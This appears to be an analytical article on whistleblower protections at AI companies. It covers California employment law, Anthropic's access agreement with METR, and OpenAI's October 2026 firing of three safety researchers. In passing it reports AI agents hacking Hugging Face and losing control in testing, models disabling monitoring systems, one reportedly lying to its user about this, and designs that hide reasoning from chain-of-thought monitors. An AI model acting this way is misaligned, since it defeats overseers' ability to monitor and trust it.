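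Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have disclosed that they have policies but have not published them in full. In a July 2025 survey, xAI explained that its policy was private because it "only applies to xAI employees", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies on safety. The same reason would justify keeping almost any company's policy secret. For Google, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) cites the company's public code of conduct, a general document for staff. Neither Meta nor Google's parent, Alphabet, answered questions about publishing a policy for Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

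AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one unnamed AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Some of the staff AIWI surveyed anonymously didn't know how their company's process worked and felt uncomfortable asking. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it. These comments do not show how common these fears are, but they suggest that a company should publish its policy, even if only for its own employees.

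The Future of Life Institute has also scored companies out of 10 on whether they make clear that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety-related whistleblowing. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports these scores:

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta | 0 |
| xAI | 0 |

Anthropic's standard severance terms included a non-disparagement clause until June 2024, when the company began removing it. A co-founder said Anthropic would not enforce the earlier clauses. Companies score higher for public statements like this one, but the scores do not measure how a company treats someone who reports a danger. Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no whistleblower protections, though they may have some that are not public.

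Employees need to know whether internal channels are safe because most whistleblowers start there. According to AIWI, three-quarters of the people in successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95% of those in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The 95% figure is high partly because so many people report to their employer first, and partly because a company can't punish someone for a confidential outside report it doesn't know about.

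### What an employee would have to prove

Section 2922 of California's Labor Code presumes that a job with no fixed length is at will. An employee fired despite her company's promise not to retaliate could try three claims besides those under whistleblower statutes.

| Claim | What she must prove |
|---|---|
| Breach of an implied contract | The policy became part of her contract, her report met its terms, and the company broke it by penalising her for the report |
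| Reliance on a promise | The company made a clear promise, she reasonably relied on it, and she suffered a loss as a result |
| Dismissal against public policy | The company dismissed her for a reason that violates a fundamental public policy found in a constitution, statute or regulation |

*Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988) shows that an implied contract can limit an employer's power to dismiss. Daniel Foley told his company that his new supervisor was under FBI investigation for embezzling from a previous employer, and later lost his job. The California Supreme Court let him argue that his years of good service, the company's assurances and its written dismissal guidelines together implied a promise not to fire him without good cause.

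Twelve years later, in *Guz v. Bechtel*, the same court made such claims harder to win. John Guz had worked at Bechtel for 22 years when it eliminated his unit. The court held that long service and good reviews did not by themselves imply job security. But it accepted that a company's written personnel policies could create enforceable limits on dismissal, even though Bechtel's policies contained a general at-will statement. This helps an employee who relies on a published non-retaliation policy, as long as she claims no more than the policy promises.

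However, the court observed that an implied promise usually cannot override an at-will clause in a contract the employee has signed. This is a serious obstacle at AI companies. AIWI notes that at-will clauses are standard at US technology companies and usually preserve management's discretion. It also criticises OpenAI for using no binding language to establish that its non-retaliation promise is enforceable. An employee could argue that the promise and the clause do not conflict, because the company may still dismiss her for any reason except the one it has specifically ruled out. This argument is reasonable, but its success is uncertain and would depend on the exact wording of the clause.

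The company can also change its policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let an employer end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice and without interfering with vested benefits. An AI company could therefore probably withdraw its promise for future reports, though it would be harder to withdraw it from someone who had already reported.

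An employee can claim that she relied on the promise even if there was no full contract. Suppose the employee in the omitted-test example planned to report anonymously to the Attorney General, but instead gave her name to the company's Compliance team because its policy promised not to retaliate. She could argue that relying on the promise exposed her. The company would reply that she had signed an at-will clause and should not have relied on a policy that appeared to contradict it. An employee who would have told her manager anyway has no such claim, because the promise did not change what she did.

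The third claim, that the firing violated public policy, does not depend on the company's promise. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield* (1980), the California Supreme Court let an employee sue after the oil company allegedly fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), it allowed a similar claim by a quality inspector who had complained only to his managers that the company was shipping defective aircraft parts. The court found the public policy in federal air-safety regulations.

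Foley lost his public policy claim because the court thought his warning served only his employer's private interest. An employee of an AI company should therefore connect her report to a law that protects the public, such as SB 53. She could then recover damages for distress and perhaps punitive damages, which a contract claim does not provide. The company's broken promise could still be useful evidence, because a jury may doubt the stated reason for a dismissal if the company ignored its own procedures.

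An arbitration clause may keep all three claims away from a jury. Federal law generally requires courts to enforce these clauses, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that would have barred employers from requiring them. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), an employer that sends certain statutory claims to arbitration must accept a neutral arbitrator, allow adequate access to evidence and pay the extra costs. California later extended these safeguards to public-policy claims, but an employee who sues only for breach of the company's promise may not have them.

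Arbitration is also usually private, so other employees may never learn whether an arbitrator enforced a company's promise. Companies can use it to restrict speech too. Transformer reports that Meta relied on an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book criticizing the company.

### How a company could make its promise binding

The simplest change would be to put the promise in the employment contract, state that it overrides the at-will clause, and let employees enforce it. To protect the employee in the omitted-test example, the policy would then need at least five things.

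1. **A defined trigger.** Protection would begin when she reports through a named channel and reasonably believes that a model is dangerous or that the company has misdescribed its safety. She would receive a dated receipt, like the strip that NASA returns to pilots.
2. **A decision-maker outside management.** Ganz and Koch want the internal channel to be independent of executives and lawyers, preferably under the board. That would suit the original report, but the board also represents the company. An arbitrator whom she and the company choose together should decide whether a dismissal was retaliation.
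3. **Deadlines.** The company might have 14 days to answer her concern, or until the model's release if that is sooner. A reply that merely promised a future review would not count.
4. **Written reasons for dismissal.** The company would tell her which rule she broke, what she did and when, and could not substitute a different reason later. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say they received nothing in writing.
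5. **Equity held safe.** Her shares would continue to vest during the dispute, in an account that neither side could touch, and she could still take part in share sales.

The contract could also copy the contributing-factor test and California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. Without them, a fired whistleblower would have to prove why she was fired while the company held most of the evidence.

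The fifth item matters a great deal because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity. The reported median pay for an engineer at Anthropic is $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay had equity that vested evenly over four years, and the company dismissed her after the first, she would lose roughly $735,000 to $952,000 in shares she had expected to earn. Nobody knows what the shares will be worth when she can sell them, but a promise that protected only vested equity, as OpenAI's did in 2024, would not cover any of this loss.

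Protecting her during a dispute would cost the company far less. If she stayed on full pay while an arbitrator took 90 days to decide, the company would spend about $137,000. An employee who expected to lose her job for poor work might file a weak report to get those 90 days of pay, so the arbitrator should be able to reject a baseless claim quickly. The company would then recover the equity that had vested during the dispute.

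### Why companies want discretion

Executives worry that strong promises would make their companies unmanageable, or let staff release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Transformer considers this fear justified. People at AI companies disagree constantly about which risks are acceptable, and someone has to make the final decision. If every researcher who lost an argument could claim protection from dismissal, managers might avoid hiring people who argue.

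Trust is also harder to define in a contract than lateness or theft. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and that it generally keeps individual employment matters private. A company that suspects a leak may also have good reason not to reveal how it found out, because that could help the next person avoid detection.

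These are good arguments against letting employees publish secrets whenever they like, but weaker ones against a promise that covers only reports to the company, regulators and named experts. Privacy is a reason not to discuss a dismissal in public, but it does not justify withholding written reasons from the dismissed employee. An arbitrator could examine sensitive evidence in private. The company could still reject the employee's advice, release the model and dismiss her for misconduct it could prove.

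### Anthropic's agreement with METR

A company can avoid some of these disputes by authorising its staff to talk to particular outsiders. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk-assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (a model's internal design) remain off limits.

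Under their final agreement, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. The company can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers have much less freedom than METR, because they need the company's approval to publish.

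The agreement also changes what Anthropic's staff can do. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company told them to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak. If the employee in the omitted-test example worked at Anthropic, she could probably show METR the management memo without breaking her confidentiality agreement or waiting for an internal process to fail. She could show METR the test logs too, unless they contained excluded material, although she should ask how to transfer the dangerous prompts safely.

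METR is also better prepared to protect such material than a newspaper is. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes staff logging in from pre-approved devices and researchers seeing only transcripts from models they have permission to examine. These precautions cannot rule out a leak, but they address part of the company's case for secrecy.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to government examiners permanently stationed in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is flattering, because a bank cannot choose its examiner or negotiate what the examiner may see. Experts quoted by Reuters worry about METR's independence for this reason. METR also cannot order Anthropic to delay a model, and neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists it as a protected recipient. If Anthropic punished an employee for something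 she told METR, the company's permission to share would help her show that she had not broken a rule. But she might still have to rely on contract claims, which at-will clauses make difficult.

Because architecture is excluded, employees can't fully explain a danger that comes from a model's design. The Wall Street Journal reports that some AI company staff discussed efforts in the summer of 2026 to build models that write down fewer steps of their reasoning, which would make them harder to monitor. An Anthropic employee who discovered such a problem could tell METR that monitoring had become less reliable, but not which design feature had caused it. If she reasonably suspected a violation of law, she could disclose that feature to the Attorney General in confidence under the federal trade-secret immunity.

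## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety or on making its models follow human intentions. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. The researchers say they leaked nothing, and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. No court appears to have heard the dispute, and OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations. Part of the dispute is about contact with METR. Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic formally authorised its own staff to have such contact.

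### What the three had been working on

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People can monitor this text for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't do. The Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, written before they joined OpenAI, that urged developers to preserve this kind of monitoring. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three of its competitors. Balesni feared that companies would build models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

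In the summer of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

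After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR carry out a limited investigation and made Korbak the technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the logs, so he was working on an inquiry that OpenAI had approved while also campaigning about how OpenAI should design its models. Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

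OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. Korbak says he warned internally that METR would get too little access. METR published its findings in late August.

Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up, according to the three researchers' letter. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown, KJZZ reports.

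### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. Some of the reported information soon became public. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted that OpenAI had acknowledged Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring. The details of how the technique worked were presumably still secret, and would have been much more useful to a competitor than what was public.

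Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. In September its security team called the three researchers, among others, into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the team suspected that Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. OpenAI apparently suspected that the researchers had given Greenblatt details of the design and that he had passed them to The Information. Security staff examined the phones and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him to disappear.

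About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

The researchers sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models, and support open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. On 7 October, an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers published their letter on X the next day.

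OpenAI replied publicly on the morning of 9 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI denied the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out".

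### The two accounts

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear rules on sensitive information, more than once | They had spoken out about safety or worked with outsiders | Disputed |
| Did they leak secrets? | It suspected them of giving Greenblatt details of its models' design | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside | Disputed, with no public evidence of a leak |
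| Did Signal matter? | It had not approved the app, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a normal security precaution | Both sides agree that Signal played a part; the wording of any rule is unknown |
| Could they talk to outsiders? | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak's job included talking to METR, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt | OpenAI did give Korbak that role; the limits of his permission are unknown |
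| What did Wang do wrong? | It had no problem with her access to an executive's email in itself | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | What OpenAI objected to is unclear |
| Did OpenAI explain itself? | It has published no details | They received no written explanation | The specific accusations are unknown |

Greenblatt also denies being the source. He told The Wall Street Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

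Korbak has described the reason OpenAI gave him in two ways. In October he wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had accused him of dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels". If OpenAI objected to the channel, its approval of his work with METR does not settle whether the dismissal was justified, because a company can reasonably let staff talk to an evaluator and still require them to use systems that keep a record. If it objected to how frankly he spoke to METR, it fired him for doing his assigned work well.

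Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much" to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. OpenAI may have had a specific document in mind, or may only have been suspicious because of how often he and Greenblatt talked.

Wang's case is different, because the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with Greenblatt. She says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had once needed the access for her work, and she says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. OpenAI's statement that it had no problem with the access itself is hard to reconcile with this accusation, unless the company objected to how often she looked or to what she did afterwards. Her request to the IT department and her report of the mistake should have left records, so an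 arbitrator could check much of her account quickly.

### Did the law protect what they did?

The public facts are too incomplete to determine whether a retaliation claim would succeed, but they show where one would be strong or weak. This analysis assumes that California law governs the researchers' employment.

Their best argument probably concerns what they said inside the company. Section 1107.1, the SB 53 provision on dangers that break no law, protects employees who are responsible for the relevant risks. Korbak and Balesni worked on safety and helped investigate a serious loss of control, so they would have a good case that it covers them. Balesni may also have told a suitable person, since a senior executive probably counts as someone with authority over him.

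What he told that executive may be a bigger problem. The law requires a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, but Balesni proposed that companies agree not to pursue a type of design. OpenAI could call this a policy proposal about models that did not exist yet. He would have a stronger claim if he had warned that Astra, or another model already in development, could escape its developer's control because nobody could read its reasoning. That warning would have had some basis. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems, and that in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

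Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, would protect only a researcher who had reported a suspected violation of law. Korbak's complaint that METR needed more access does not obviously describe a violation. It might describe one if OpenAI's published safety framework had promised outside investigators that access, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

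Neither law lists METR, Redwood or Greenblatt among the people an employee can tell. Korbak could argue that METR was acting as OpenAI's investigator, since the company had brought it in. But section 1102.5 protects reports to a colleague with authority to investigate, and METR's staff worked for METR, not OpenAI. A court would have to read the section beyond its ordinary meaning to include them.

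Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job isn't enough to protect him under section 1102.5. The section can protect an employee whose job includes reporting problems, but only if she reports a kind of problem it covers to a person it covers. His assignment helps him more in answering the charge of misconduct. If OpenAI told him to discuss the hack with METR, it can't easily treat those discussions as a leak, unless he went beyond what it had authorised.

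Wang revealed nothing confidential by publicly supporting a slowdown, and the whistleblower laws protect reports of dangers or violations rather than opinions about how fast the industry should move. To be protected, she would need to identify a report of her own. The letter of 8 October can't serve as that report for any of the three, because OpenAI had already fired them by then.

OpenAI's own policy may cover more of what the researchers did, because its promise not to retaliate covers safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. A proposal about opaque models made to a manager or executive plausibly qualifies. But the policy does not list independent evaluators either, and the promise would be hard to enforce.

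### What would show a pretext

Balesni calls the dismissals "pretextual". Proof that OpenAI gave false reasons would help the researchers but might not be enough, because under at-will employment a false explanation matters mainly if it hides an unlawful reason. The researchers would also need to show that they had made a legally protected report, or that OpenAI had broken an enforceable promise.

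If the three researchers had a retaliation claim, OpenAI's treatment of other staff could be important evidence, as such comparisons were in the BNSF and BofI cases. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. If some of them had used disappearing messages with outsiders, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation about Signal would look weak. The explanation would look much stronger if OpenAI had dismissed people with no record of safety advocacy for the same conduct.

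Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" across Silicon Valley. That may be true of private conversations, but a company investigating a serious incident has good reason to want a record. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states told OpenAI to preserve all communications that might be relevant to the hack. If OpenAI received that letter before Korbak's chats with Greenblatt, it would have a legitimate objection to the use of disappearing messages. None of the news reports mentions OpenAI making this argument, and it would carry less weight if the company first thought of it in court.

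The timing of the dismissals would help both sides. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation would cover 3 July to 1 October, which includes Balesni's proposal and METR's investigation, but the presumption may not apply to reports of dangers that break no law. OpenAI can cite The Information's article, published one month before the dismissals, to support its claim that it was looking for a leak.

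The researchers would also have to show that whoever decided to fire them knew about their warnings. Pachocki was in the Slack channel where Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal, and a board member and a senior executive heard about Balesni's own version. It is not public whether any of them took part in the decision. Emails in which managers complained about the proposal would be powerful evidence for the researchers, while emails from before the proposal in which the security team worried about the same chats would be powerful evidence for OpenAI.

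The deleted messages might have shown whether Korbak or Balesni gave away a secret in those chats. Without them, neither side can prove it either way. Under the contributing-factor test, the missing evidence would mainly hurt OpenAI once the researchers had shown that a protected report played a part in their dismissal. But OpenAI could rely on its communication rules instead of proving a leak, and a jury may distrust people whose messages were deleted.

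### The pilot with METR and Redwood

Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. So far it does not seem to have. On 22 October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. A spokeswoman said OpenAI would soon announce continuing collaborations with several organisations. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Sam Altman had promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

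The pilot is some evidence that OpenAI was not trying to shut evaluators out. It is weaker evidence about why the company fired these three people, since a company can welcome an evaluator and still punish an employee who tells the evaluator too much. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI suspected of leaking, so further work with METR could bring OpenAI's staff into official contact with him.

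### Three other departures

OpenAI had previously fired a researcher over contact with outsiders, dismissing Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believed that OpenAI had other motives. In a 2024 summary of Aschenbrenner's account, Zvi mentions his security memo and his refusal to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. Zvi stressed that this was only one side, though OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week.

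Aschenbrenner's position resembles Balesni's. Both shared something they considered harmless with outside researchers, and the whistleblower laws would protect neither disclosure because of who received it. Both have a better argument based on what they told people inside the company. Balesni's position is stronger than Aschenbrenner's if he can prove that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. The resemblance does not show that OpenAI acted improperly either time, because a company that strictly enforces its secrecy rules would also dismiss people in both cases.

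In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed an executive who had objected to one of its products. The sequence suggests that the objection led to the dismissal, but does not establish it. The law also does not automatically protect an internal objection to a product. To be protected in California, the executive would have needed to report a suspected violation of law or, if responsible for the relevant risks, a danger of catastrophe. Someone who objects that a product is unwise, or harmful in smaller ways, can be dismissed without having a claim under either of the laws that protect such reports.

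Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, instead resigned in September and warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. He was still at Anthropic when METR published its report on the Hugging Face hack, which he called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Lawmakers noticed his warning, and Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then endorsed the idea of pacing AI development.

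Because Coxon resigned, he has no dismissal to challenge and did not have to prove that his warning was a protected disclosure. A general warning about what researchers believe reveals no test logs or designs. His warning was effective partly because METR had already published the evidence, with help from Korbak as OpenAI's contact. An employee whose only evidence is private, such as the memo in the omitted-test example, would have no public report to cite if she resigned. She would have to ask people to trust her without seeing the evidence, or risk breaching her confidentiality agreement by sharing it.

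### The effect on colleagues

The three researchers wrote that dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Korbak later said former colleagues had told them about being "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that staff will be too frightened to tell auditors what is really happening.

All of this evidence that employees are afraid comes from people who have a reason to believe it, and Korbak's account is second-hand. No survey or count of internal reports has confirmed it. But frightened employees are unlikely to give interviews, so the lack of public complaints from current staff shows little either way. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's warning about chilling effects implies that employees could be afraid even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. OpenAI's staff know that the company fired two people who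 worked with outsiders, but they apparently don't know which messages the company objected to.

OpenAI could reduce the fear without discussing anybody's case. Korbak wants AI companies to set clear rules on how staff may interact with auditors. OpenAI could say which subjects are off limits, as Anthropic has, and which messaging systems staff must use. If the employee in the omitted-test example worked at OpenAI and METR was examining the company, she should get written permission to discuss the missing test and use only the approved system. This would make it harder to accuse her of misconduct, but her managers might be able to read everything she told METR. A channel that keeps a record but that her managers can't read would be better for both her and OpenAI.

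The 15 states that wrote to OpenAI about the hack also asked it to protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct. California was not among them, but it sued the company on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI, among many other things, of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. NPR does not say whether this refers to the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

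The lawsuit is unlikely to decide whether OpenAI treated the three researchers fairly. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on the Labor Code. But the lawsuit may give the researchers someone safer to tell than METR. The Attorney General says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused to give details of all the incidents. Korbak and Balesni helped investigate the best-known one. If they reasonably suspect a violation of law, they can tell the Attorney General in confidence what they know, and the federal trade-secret immunity would cover even the information OpenAI most wants to keep secret.
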